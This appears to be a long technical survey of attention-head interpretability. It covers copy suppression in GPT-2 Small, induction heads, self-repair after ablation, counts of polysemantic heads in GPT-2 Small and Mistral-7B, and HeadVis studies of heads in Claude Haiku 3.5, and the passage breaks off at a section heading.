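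They applied the method to two induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears early in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head should attend to "ley" and predict it. The standard account of how this works makes three claims:

- The head's query depends only on the current token, "urs".
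- Its key at "ley" depends only on a previous-token head, which has recorded that "urs" came before.
- Its value depends only on the source token, "ley".

The researchers tested these claims at tokens after which induction is often useful. The average loss there was 0.160 normally, and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. If $L$ is the loss when only the inputs named in the account come from the real text, the share of the heads' effect that the account explains is

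$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The standard account explained only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Tested separately, the claim about the query scored 51%, the claim about the key 79% and the claim about the value 90%. The errors added up when all three claims applied together.

The gap showed that these heads use more information than the standard account describes. They seem to match several recent tokens, so they have more information when both "D" and "urs" repeat than when only "urs" does. Several heads in the layer below also supply information, including some that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

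A broader account that included these sources explained 89%, according to the researchers' summary, though their step-by-step results give 86% for the final version. An earlier version reached 91%, but it let several lower heads run unaltered. This made a high score easier to reach, because the earlier version made fewer claims about how those heads work.

All of these accounts describe heads that perform induction. The standard account scored poorly because it was wrong about how the heads find their target, and no second function was needed to explain the gap. The 35% can't be compared directly with head 10.7's 76.9%, because the 35% measures loss at tokens selected for induction, while the 76.9% measures changes in predictions across ordinary text.

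### What the remaining 23.1% may be

Some of the unexplained effect is probably a looser form of copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues examined pairs of source and destination tokens. In 42% of the pairs, the source was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the source, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap".

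The OV restriction would remove much of this, because it keeps only the part of the output that lowers the source token's own logit. Broadening the rule to include related words seems more reasonable than counting their suppression as a second function. The broader rule, "suppresses a predicted word if it or a closely related word has already appeared", still rules out most other behaviours, including succession and acronym completion.

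It is less clear whether the rule fully describes where the head attends. The QK restriction is mild because, in a passage of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the output from 50 of them, along with the head's normal attention to those 50, whatever caused it. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each source token. This explained just 25% of the head's effect, even without restricting what the head wrote. The score rose to 61% after they included related words and learned a separate adjustment for every token in the vocabulary.

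McDougall and colleagues write that this result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions", but they then report evidence against that conclusion. Under the stricter test, 57 of 6,000 predictions differed substantially from normal, and in 39 of those the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They infer that the test was missing cases of copy suppression, probably involving names, and not that the head was doing a different task. This seems the better explanation of the 39 cases, but it tells us less about the other 18 or the thousands of predictions with smaller differences.

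No score of this kind can show that a head has only one function. The missing 23.1% could come from an imprecise description, many tiny effects or one unrelated function, and it is large enough to include a substantial one. Researchers would have to read examples of what the rule leaves unexplained to tell which. The evidence so far strongly supports one main function but doesn't establish that head 10.7 is monosemantic.

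### A third label: the factual head

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) later described another role for the same heads in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer, "Google", above the true one, "Apple", in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 shifted the output towards the true answer and accounted for 33% and 37% of the total effect against the false one.

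Ortu and colleagues found that these heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit without raising the logit for "Apple", though they could easily be mistaken for a store of facts or a mechanism that rejects false statements. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed their finding. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the model chose the true answer in about 50% of cases instead of 4%.

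Strengthening the heads should do no harm on true prompts if they reject falsehoods, but should make the model worse at repeating a true statement if they suppress copies. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing each false statement with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple". Multiplying the heads' attention by five lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten lowered it to below 70%.

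Their results also suggest that the true answer often came from elsewhere in the prompt. In 62% of the original prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the other prompts. For 45% of those other prompts, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing "Google" makes other words more likely, but the heads don't supply the true answer.

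The strength of the effect depended on the type of answer, such as a place or a language. In GPT-2 the two heads still favoured the true answer in every category, so this looks like one function with varying strength. Head 24.5 of the larger Pythia-6.9B, however, favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. These effects nearly cancelled out across all the prompts, so anyone who looked only at the average would have dismissed the head as unimportant.

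### How other heads compensate for an ablation

Copy suppression also helps to explain a puzzling result from ablation experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, a later one partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and might be expected to teach the rest to compensate.

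Suppose that in the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers add 3 to the logit for "John" and head 10.7 subtracts 1. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the model no longer predicts "John" strongly, so head 10.7 has nothing to suppress and stops subtracting. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3, so the ablation underestimates the name movers' contribution by a third. Head 10.7 could also appear to be a backup for the name movers, although its function has not changed.

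McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small by ablating the three main name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation. Most of the rest came from heads that do act as backups, which attend more to names when the name movers' output is removed and then copy those names. When the name movers predict "John", head 10.7 attends to "John" more, while the backup heads attend to it less.

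Compensation also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of an ablated head's direct effect that the rest of the model makes up for. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right token's logit was higher without the head than with it.

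Perhaps 30% of the self-repair involved no other head. Before calculating logits, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

This affects any attempt to separate a head's functions by ablation. If other heads can take over function A but not function B, then ablating the head will make A look less important than B, even if the head normally contributes equally to both.

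Head 11.10 also suppresses copies and can partly substitute for head 10.7. If "love" is still strongly predicted because head 10.7 failed to lower it, head 11.10 will lower it instead. This doesn't distort the 76.9% figure, which covers only head 10.7's direct effect on the logits. Head 10.7's indirect effects seem to be small. Removing them raised the average loss by 0.0016, compared with about 0.01 for the direct effect. About half of the 0.0016 increase came through head 11.10.

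### From one head to a wider pattern

The 2023 version of the study was subtitled "Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head", and in it McDougall and colleagues presented head 10.7 as having one main role across all of GPT-2's training data. The 2024 version calls copy suppression a "motif" that appears in many models. Both versions give the same main figures for head 10.7, but the later one moves the comparison with anti-induction from an appendix into the main text and adds results for Meta's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

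Those results show that the two narrow labels don't always go together. The Llama models have heads that suppress copies on ordinary text, but their effects are weaker, and some of them don't perform anti-induction on repeated random tokens. The models also have no clear division between positive and negative heads when they complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. One function explains both labels for head 10.7, but researchers would have to check whether the same is true of a similar head in another model.

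Neither version establishes why such heads form, but McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The heads might make the model less overconfident, or correct a tendency to copy that it learned earlier in training. They might also keep the model from repeating the current token, which could otherwise result from using the same matrix to read and predict tokens. This last explanation can't be complete, because copy suppression also appears, more weakly, in Pythia models that use separate matrices.

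Some evidence now suggests that copying develops before suppression. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training on prompts similar to the one about Mary and John. Early on, the models did worse than chance because they favoured the name that had appeared twice, which is the wrong answer. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32% of prompts. Several heads were already copying the repeated name, but head 8.9, which would later suppress it most, gave it less than 1% of its attention. After another 1,000 training steps, head 8.9 gave it 85%.

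Dahiya and Blondin then put the final weights of head 8.9 into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the right name. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in a model with 410 million parameters and 41% in one with 1 billion.

We would expect this order if suppression develops to correct excessive copying, but it could also come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin propose changing how copying develops during training and measuring whether suppression changes too. They identified the suppressing heads on a narrow task, where lowering the repeated name's score gives the right answer. Nobody has yet shown that copy suppression is the main function of head 8.9 on ordinary text.

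## How common polysemantic heads are: counts in GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B

Researchers singled out head 10.7 and the other heads described so far because each had stood out in some narrow test, so these heads can't show how common polysemanticity is. Two studies have covered every head in a model. One looked at what heads write and estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic. The other looked at where heads attend and classified 98% of the heads in Mistral-7B, a larger open model, as "diffuse". The two percentages measure different things, and neither study directly counted heads with unrelated functions.

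### Splitting a layer's output into features

The first count comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads writes, without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for. SAEs are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. An SAE may learn tens of thousands of features, but in GPT-2 Small only 3 to 21 were active at a typical position, depending on the layer.

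Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads. At every position, each head averages its value vectors, weighted by attention, into a vector of 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues joined the 12 vectors end to end to make one vector $z$ of 768 numbers, and trained an SAE for each layer to reconstruct it:

$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. The term $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon$ is what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

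Because $z$ has not yet passed through the output matrix $W_O$, the first 64 numbers in each direction belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. Each direction therefore splits into 12 slices, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head $k$, the head's share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

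Suppose one head's slice has a length of 0.9 and the other 11 have a length of 0.13 each. The first head's share is 0.9/2.33, or about 39%. If all 12 heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 8%.

An SAE trained on a whole layer, instead of on one head, can represent features that several heads produce together. In layer 2, for example, one feature is active on words that come after the name "Dave". Head 2.2 has the largest share of this feature, only 18%, and head 2.4 has 17%. A list of the features that depend most on a single head would probably omit it.

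To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the text where it was active, the source tokens that activated it and the logits it raised. One layer 9 feature is active after numbers such as "16" and raises the logit for "17". Its largest contributions come from head 9.1, which earlier work had identified as a successor head. Similarly, head 10.7, the copy suppression head, is the largest contributor to a layer 10 feature that suppresses repeated tokens.

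### Reading ten features per head

For each head, an annotator read the ten features in which the head had the largest share, and judged whether they belonged together:

| Judgement of the ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads in the first row may be monosemantic. They include 6.9, whose features all involve induction; 4.11, which attends to the previous token; and 8.1, which copies prepositions such as "with" and "from". The 90% estimate counts all the other heads as polysemantic. Counting the eight heads that have one or two exceptions as monosemantic would lower it to 85%.

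In layers 0 to 3, the features mostly concerned single words, word pairs and other simple patterns. By layers 7 to 9, they included phrases that give reasons, relationships of time and distance, and specific concepts. Many features in the last layer made grammatical adjustments.

Most of these judgements involved grouping features that each covered only part of a function. In another small model, the researchers found hundreds of induction features that each predicted a single token. One was active when the current token had appeared earlier just before "board", and it raised the logit for "board". An induction head may contribute to many such features, so an annotator who recognises what they have in common can count ten different features as one function.

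### Checking head 10.2 by ablation

Two kinds of feature found in a head may not both affect the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues tested whether they do in head 10.2, whose top features suggested two unrelated functions. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", where the second "8" repeats the first. The other was continuing web addresses with plausible characters, such as the random-looking string after "pic.twitter.com/".

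They wrote artificial prompts for each task, ablated the 12 heads in layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. If every head had been equally likely to rank first on each task, the chance of 10.2 ranking first on both would have been 1 in 144.

However, the heads may not have been equally likely to rank first. If head 10.2 usually writes larger vectors than its neighbours, removing it could hurt performance the most on almost any text. A third set of prompts that needed neither digits nor web addresses would have helped rule this out.

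Even so, this is fairly good evidence of two functions, because the features had predicted both effects and one rule can't easily explain them. To copy a digit, the head has to find a particular character earlier in the text. A new web address contains characters that haven't appeared earlier, so the head can only make characters of the right kind more likely. But the researchers ran this two-task test on one of the 130 heads they counted as polysemantic. For the others, the evidence is the annotator's reading of ten features.

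### Two induction heads in one layer

The same method helped explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.1's top features were active when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. Head 5.5's features usually needed only one matching token. After "New York Times ... New York", both heads should attend to "Times", but head 5.1 should attend to it less if the earlier "New" is replaced with another word.

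Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without SAEs. They defined a head's induction score as its average attention to the token that induction would predict. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1's score was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more matched. Head 5.5's score was already about 0.7 with one matching token.

Next, they took passages of real text with longer matches and replaced a token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. In a random sample of training text, at positions where either head attended strongly, head 5.1 was mostly following long matches and head 5.5 mostly short ones.

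Both heads perform variants of one function. They continue the text as an earlier passage did, but differ in how much of that passage has to match. The label "induction head" is less reliable for head 5.1 unless it specifies the length of the match, but it doesn't need to include a second function.

Sometimes one function can even look like two opposite ones. In sentences about Mary and John, Wang, Variengien and colleagues had labelled head 8.6 an "S-inhibition" head, because it steers the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for subject). SAE features suggest that how it does this depends on the order of the names:

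- In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the name after the first "and" is the repeated one. Head 8.6 reduces a name mover's attention to it.
- In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the name after "and" is the right answer. Head 8.6 increases the name mover's attention to it.

Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these effects across 100 prompts. The word "inhibition" fits only the first case, but "steers attention towards the name that has not been repeated" fits both.

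### Is 90% too high or too low?

Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, reasoning that one unrelated feature is enough to dispute that a head is monosemantic, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it is. This would be right if every feature were a real part of what the head does and the annotator always recognised related features, but neither is safe to assume.

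Head 5.10 shows how hard it can be to decide whether functions are related. All ten of its top features respond to the topic of a passage and raise the logits of words connected to that topic. The annotator classified the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that it could plausibly be a general "context" head with one function. The second reading seems better, because the description "promotes words related to the current topic" predicts all ten features and still rules out induction, succession and copy suppression. If other heads in the last row of the table are like this one, the 90% figure is too high.

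The annotator also sometimes grouped behaviors more generously. Head 9.9, a name mover, was among the 14 candidates even though its features included some induction as well as name copying. Both behaviors promote a token that has already appeared, so grouping them is reasonable, but a stricter annotator might have listed two functions.

The figure could also be too high because people can't interpret some features. In random samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 80% on average, with a low of 60% in layer 8. If a head had a single function and each of its top ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable only about 11% of the time, so the head would usually be left out of the first row of the table. The real effect is probably smaller. Head 8.1 passed despite being in layer 8, which suggests that the features most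 closely tied to one head are easier to interpret than random ones.

The figure could also be too low. The researchers examined only ten features per head, or 120 per layer, while the layer 5 SAE has more than 44,000, including any that are never active. They ranked features by the length of their slices, not by how often they were active or how much they affected predictions, so a function could matter a great deal in ordinary text without producing any of the ten features with the largest shares. The ranking also favours features that one head produces almost alone, so it tends to miss functions that several heads share.

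The SAEs could have missed some functions, and an annotator can't find a head's second function if the SAE never learned the features for it. When the researchers replaced a layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model still handled the sentences about Mary and John well for layers 1 to 6. There were noticeable errors for layers 0 and 7 to 11, which contain half of the heads. The researchers suspect that the SAEs for the later layers lack some features for suppressing copied names.

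### Where attention goes in Mistral-7B

The second count comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, which Mark Oskin of the University of Washington published in November 2026. It surveys Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads on 102,400 destination tokens, drawn from 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each in four novels. The count doesn't depend on features or on an annotator.

Oskin first set aside idle attention, which made up 60% of the total. This included all attention to the opening marker, to the first 64 positions of a passage, to newlines, and to any token that received more than 5% of the attention in its passage. Oskin then sorted the rest into twelve "operations", according to where the source token was in relation to the destination. Some operations are simply distances, such as attending to the previous token. Others depend on the text, such as attending to an induction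 target. The table below combines some of the twelve:

| Source token | Share of non-idle attention |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or the tokens before them | 2.5% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers and formatting | 5.7% |
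| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| None of the twelve: function words, such as "the", at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |

Oskin measured how specialised each head was by the share of its non-idle attention that went to its top operation. One head was near-pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, that share was only 23%. Counting distant function words as a thirteenth operation changed the totals to one near-pure head, 91 mixed and 932 diffuse.

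Combining operations had a much larger effect. When Oskin grouped the twelve operations into four broad families, the number of near-pure heads rose from 1 to 191, although the heads themselves had not changed. These 191 counted as near-pure because almost all of their attention was local. Another 159 heads mixed two families, and 674 combined local attention with attention to distant words. The count depends too much on the choice of categories to establish how many heads are polysemantic.

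### Why a diffuse head may have only one function

A head that copies names might find the right name 5, 30 or 200 tokens back in different sentences. The census would divide this attention among three operations, though the head did the same thing each time. Conversely, the census would rate a head that always attended to the previous token as perfectly pure. Such a head could still both copy names and increment numbers, because what it writes depends on the token it reads.

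A comparison across layers suggests that a study of positions alone could overlook a lot. In Mistral-7B, the current token and the nearest 64 received 48% to 57% of non-idle attention in every group of layers. In GPT-2 Small, the features changed across layers from single words to abstract concepts and back to grammar. The comparison is loose because these are different models.

The purity score also averages over positions, so it can't distinguish a head that switches between behaviours from one that mixes them. A head that gives all its attention to the previous token at half of the positions and all of it to an induction target at the other half would score 50%. A head that splits its attention equally between the two at every position would get the same score, although it doesn't switch between behaviours as head 1.4 of the four-layer code model does.

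Excluding idle attention could also hide functions, and it makes less sense for code than for novels. When head 1.4 handles indentation, it attends to tokens that combine a newline with spaces. If the census treated these tokens as newlines, it would discard this attention as idle.

The 0.1% share for matching quotation marks and brackets is also easy to misread, because an operation with that share could still be the main function of several heads. Suppose a closing mark is needed at 2% of positions, and one head gives all of its attention to the matching opening mark at those positions and none at others. If all 1,024 heads have equal amounts of non-idle attention, this head would account for only 0.002% of the total. The share might also be much higher in code, which has far more brackets than a novel.

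Oskin tested whether some kinds of attention could directly predict the next word, but did not ablate any heads in the census. For each of the largest operations, the test used the 16 heads that performed it most. One simple rule was to copy the word that had followed the current token at the place these heads attended to. Oskin added each rule to a predictor based on word counts and checked how often the combined predictor's top prediction matched the model's.

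The rule for distant content words increased agreement by about 1.6 percentage points, while the rules for the current token, the previous token and tokens 9 to 16 back added at most 0.08 points. Local attention could still be vital, because later layers may use the information it gathers. But the result shows that two heads with equally clear attention patterns can contribute very differently to predictions.

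The census is more informative about the difference between GPT-2's heads 5.1 and 5.5, because it measured how attention depends on match length. On average across Mistral-7B, an induction target received 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance when one token matched, and 3.8 times as much when two did. Of the 107 heads with a strong preference for one-token matches, 101 had a clearly stronger preference for longer ones. So the preference for longer matches is widespread, and induction heads may differ mainly in how strong that preference is.

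### Whether labels hold from one sample to another

If a head has several functions, its label might change with the text. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how stable such labels are in five Pythia models with 1,088 heads in total. They used sequences of five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. They gave each head one of four labels (previous-token, resting on the first token, induction or diffuse) based on its average attention from the final position.

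The researchers repeated the process with two new sets of sequences. The labels agreed across all three sets for 77% to 87% of heads, depending on the model. In a model with 384 heads, the labels of about 50 to 88 heads would change even though the task stayed the same.

Most of these changes probably don't reveal second functions. To be labelled previous-token, for example, a head had to give the previous token at least 20% of its attention on average. A head that gave it 21% in one sample and 19% in the next could change labels while doing almost the same thing. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. The labels also depended on how induction was defined. The researchers based the induction label on attention to the earlier copy of the current word. The more usual definition, attention to the word after that copy, gave the same label for 87% of heads.

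Even if the labels were stable, they could miss a second function. Makou and colleagues used the copying sequences because they expect a head's role to depend on the kind of text, so their labels apply only to the copying task.

Their main experiment also shows that different components in two samples need not mean different functions. They searched for the connections between components that each model needs for copying, using common words in some searches and rarer words in others. The searches gave different results, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core achieved at least 99% of the performance of the full set. The method could also detect real differences. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, it distinguished the rules in the six models where ablation had shown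 that they used different components.

Ablation results can vary between samples too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked the heads of Pythia-410M by how much each mattered for copying a single example, then compared the top 16 heads for pairs of examples. In eight comparisons, the two lists shared between 2 and 10 heads, about 6 on average. Two random lists of 16 from the model's 384 heads would share fewer than one on average. So the model used many of the same heads for different examples, but a researcher who tested only one example would have missed several heads that mattered for the other.

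Labels seem to be more stable for the heads that perform a behaviour most strongly. Oskin split the text of four novels into two halves and chose the 16 Mistral-7B heads that were most useful for reading distant words in each half. Thirteen heads appeared in both lists. Because both halves came from the same books, the overlap is only weak evidence that the heads would behave the same way on code or conversation.

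### Heads that help with several translation problems

Translation offers a different test, because a model may need the same head for several languages. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es" based on the gender of the German noun the pronoun refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied problems like this in four models that translated English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

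Researchers forced individual heads to give 99% of their attention to a chosen word and measured whether the model picked the right translation more often. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, they made the sixth head in the eighteenth layer attend from the German pronoun to the noun it referred to, which raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, from 83%. The same head also helped with other languages and other kinds of ambiguity when directed to different words. They found similar "general-purpose" heads in the other three models they tested.

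A head that serves several relations between words may not be polysemantic. Maka and colleagues suspect that what these heads write has a common component useful for several problems. A head that passes on information about whichever earlier word it reads could help with both a German pronoun and a Russian one by doing the same thing. We would need to compare what the head writes in each case to know whether it has one function or two.

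Forcing a head's attention also shows what the head could contribute, which may differ from what it normally does. In the same model, some heads already attended strongly to relevant words, but reducing that attention almost to zero did not significantly lower accuracy, perhaps because other heads supplied the same information.

### What each study counts

The four main studies would treat the same head differently because they have different ideas of what a second function looks like:

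| Study | What it examines | What would suggest a second function | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | What a head writes | A top feature unlike the others | Functions outside the top ten features |
| Oskin | Where a head attends | Attention to a second kind of position | Differences in what the head writes |
| Makou and colleagues | The strongest attention pattern on one task | Nothing, because each head gets one label | Any function besides the labelled one |
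| Maka and colleagues | The effect of forcing a head's attention | Better translations from a second relation | Functions unrelated to translation |

Whether a head counts as specialised or diffuse can depend on the measure used. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* assigns each head to one of six classes by comparing its attention to certain positions with an even spread over the other tokens. A head qualifies for its strongest class if the ratio is at least 30. In a text of 513 tokens, an even spread over the other 512 gives each about 0.2%, so 6% of a head's attention is enough. Suppose a head gives 10% to the previous token, 8% to an induction target and the rest to scattered words. This method would label it a previous-token head and leave out the induction, while the head would probably count as diffuse in the census.

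The reading of GPT-2 Small comes closest to counting functions, since it was at least based on what each head writes. Most of that model's heads probably have more than one function, because otherwise the annotator must have split one function into several in dozens of heads. But the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 90%, and it comes from a model with only about 100 million parameters. The census of Mistral-7B shows that few heads are restricted to one kind of position, but almost any number of heads could still be polysemantic.

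Researchers could get a better estimate from a random sample of 30 heads. They would ablate each one on ordinary text and sort the predictions that changed into related and unrelated groups. If 27 of the 30 were polysemantic, the 95% confidence interval for the whole model would run from about 73% to 98%. That range is wide, but the estimate would be based on functions that affect the model's predictions. Studying each head this way would take a lot of work, however.

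## Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 examined on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues studied a few heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 in detail with HeadVis, a tool they built at Anthropic and published in May 2026. Earlier Anthropic research had labelled one of these heads for helping to break lines of text and another for helping to answer multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the line-breaking head has three behaviours, while the multiple-choice head may have a single function that is much broader than its label. A third head follows a clear rule on test sentences, but the rule covers only part of what the head does elsewhere.

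### How HeadVis works

A researcher using HeadVis picks a head, reads passages from a large sample of text, and hovers over a token to see which earlier tokens the head attends to from it. The code that Luger and colleagues released sorts the passages into ten groups by how strongly the head attends in them, so researchers can read weak and moderate examples as well as the strongest. It ignores the first token when ranking passages so that an inactive head doesn't look active.

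Other researchers can now use the tool on open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, all using text from the Pile.

HeadVis can also list the feature pairs that contribute most to a single attention score. The toy head's score was a sum over such pairs, but a real score has further terms. Kamath and colleagues, who described the method in 2025, add two things to the features at each position: a constant $\beta$ that is the same in every text, and a remainder that the features miss. The score is then

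$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, M_{ab} + \sum_b g_b\,(W_Q \beta)\cdot(W_K u_b) + \dots$$

The second sum pairs the constant at the destination with features at the source, so it measures how much the head favors certain sources regardless of the destination. The other terms involve the source's constant and the two remainders. A similar calculation links features at the source to features in the head's output.

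In a poem, one induction head attended from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the newline after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so ordinary induction can't explain this. The pair of features that contributed most to the attention was one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a newline after an "ee" sound. The head's output was ordinary copying, since it attended to a newline and promoted a newline. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or "aunt" with "uncle".

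Kamath and colleagues point out that feature pairs explain one score but not the whole attention pattern, which also depends on the scores of other sources. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for matches differently, by splitting the space that a head's queries and keys share into low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. Scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these parts.

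### Where the two labels came from

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to illustrate what they saw as the main unsolved problem, explaining why a head attends to one place and not another. These questions interested them because the model's answer depends on which option it attends to.

Kamath and colleagues then asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model chose 1945, and a fairly small set of heads carried information from that option to the answer. In these heads, a "correct answer" feature at the option matched a feature indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" feature also matched the constant at the destination, so the heads seem to favour correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the model is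 about to answer a multiple-choice question. To confirm this, they weakened the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, which shifted the model's answer.

The standing preference was an early sign that these heads might be useful outside multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues warned that they labelled heads by their role on the prompt under study, and that they generally expected the same heads to have other roles on broader text. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were similarly careful in *Circuits Updates*, calling a head an "answer selection head" if choosing correct answers was "at least one mechanism" it implemented.

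The other label came from research on line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at fixed widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model started a new line.

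The main steps are as follows:

1. Several early heads together estimate how many characters the current line contains so far.
2. At each newline, a partly different set of heads measures the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Later heads compare the two numbers and attend to the newline when the current line is nearly full.
4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it plans to write.

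Gurnee and colleagues did not settle how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the largest width, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

### The line-width head

One of the heads that measure line width is in an early layer. When Luger and colleagues looked at it in HeadVis, they found three behaviours:

- **Newlines:** it attends from a newline to the previous newline, which is the behaviour behind its label.
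- **Years:** in 1776, it attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** in "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

These accounted for most of the examples they read, with few left over.

These tokens look very different, but the head could still be turning them into similar queries and keys. To check, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the largest vectors, then plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately, each along its first few PCA directions. Years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers coloured the points by behaviour using simple rules about the tokens, so the colouring could not have created the clusters.

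Luger and colleagues use such plots only to suggest hypotheses, because clusters may have no effect on attention. Suppose the queries for years are (10, 1), the queries for split words are (−10, 1), and every key is (0, 3). The queries form two distant clusters, but every score is 3. Conversely, two behaviours that differ only in directions with little variation would look like one cluster.

The clusters among the outputs are better evidence, because they mean that the head adds different vectors to the residual stream in the three cases. Later layers might still not use some of these vectors, and the researchers report no ablation of the head that would settle this. The evidence for use is strongest for newlines. Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that represents the space left on a line, which depends on line width, and this had a large effect only where the next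 token was a newline. Joining split words probably also helps, because later layers need the information that "ability" is the end of a longer word. The plots included only the pairs with the largest outputs, so they could have missed a fourth behaviour with smaller ones.

The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three digits, but when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Individual examples had not suggested any exceptions. In those examples, the feature pairs joined "current token is 1" at the source with a feature for the three digits at the destination. The researchers don't explain the cut-off, and it might be different in another prompt.

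The description "attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1" is therefore right for 987 of the 1,000 years, or 98.7%. It would probably be right less often on ordinary text, because people write about the 1990s much more often than about most medieval years. If the 13 exceptions made up 15% of mentions, the description would be wrong 15% of the time.

### The answer-selection head

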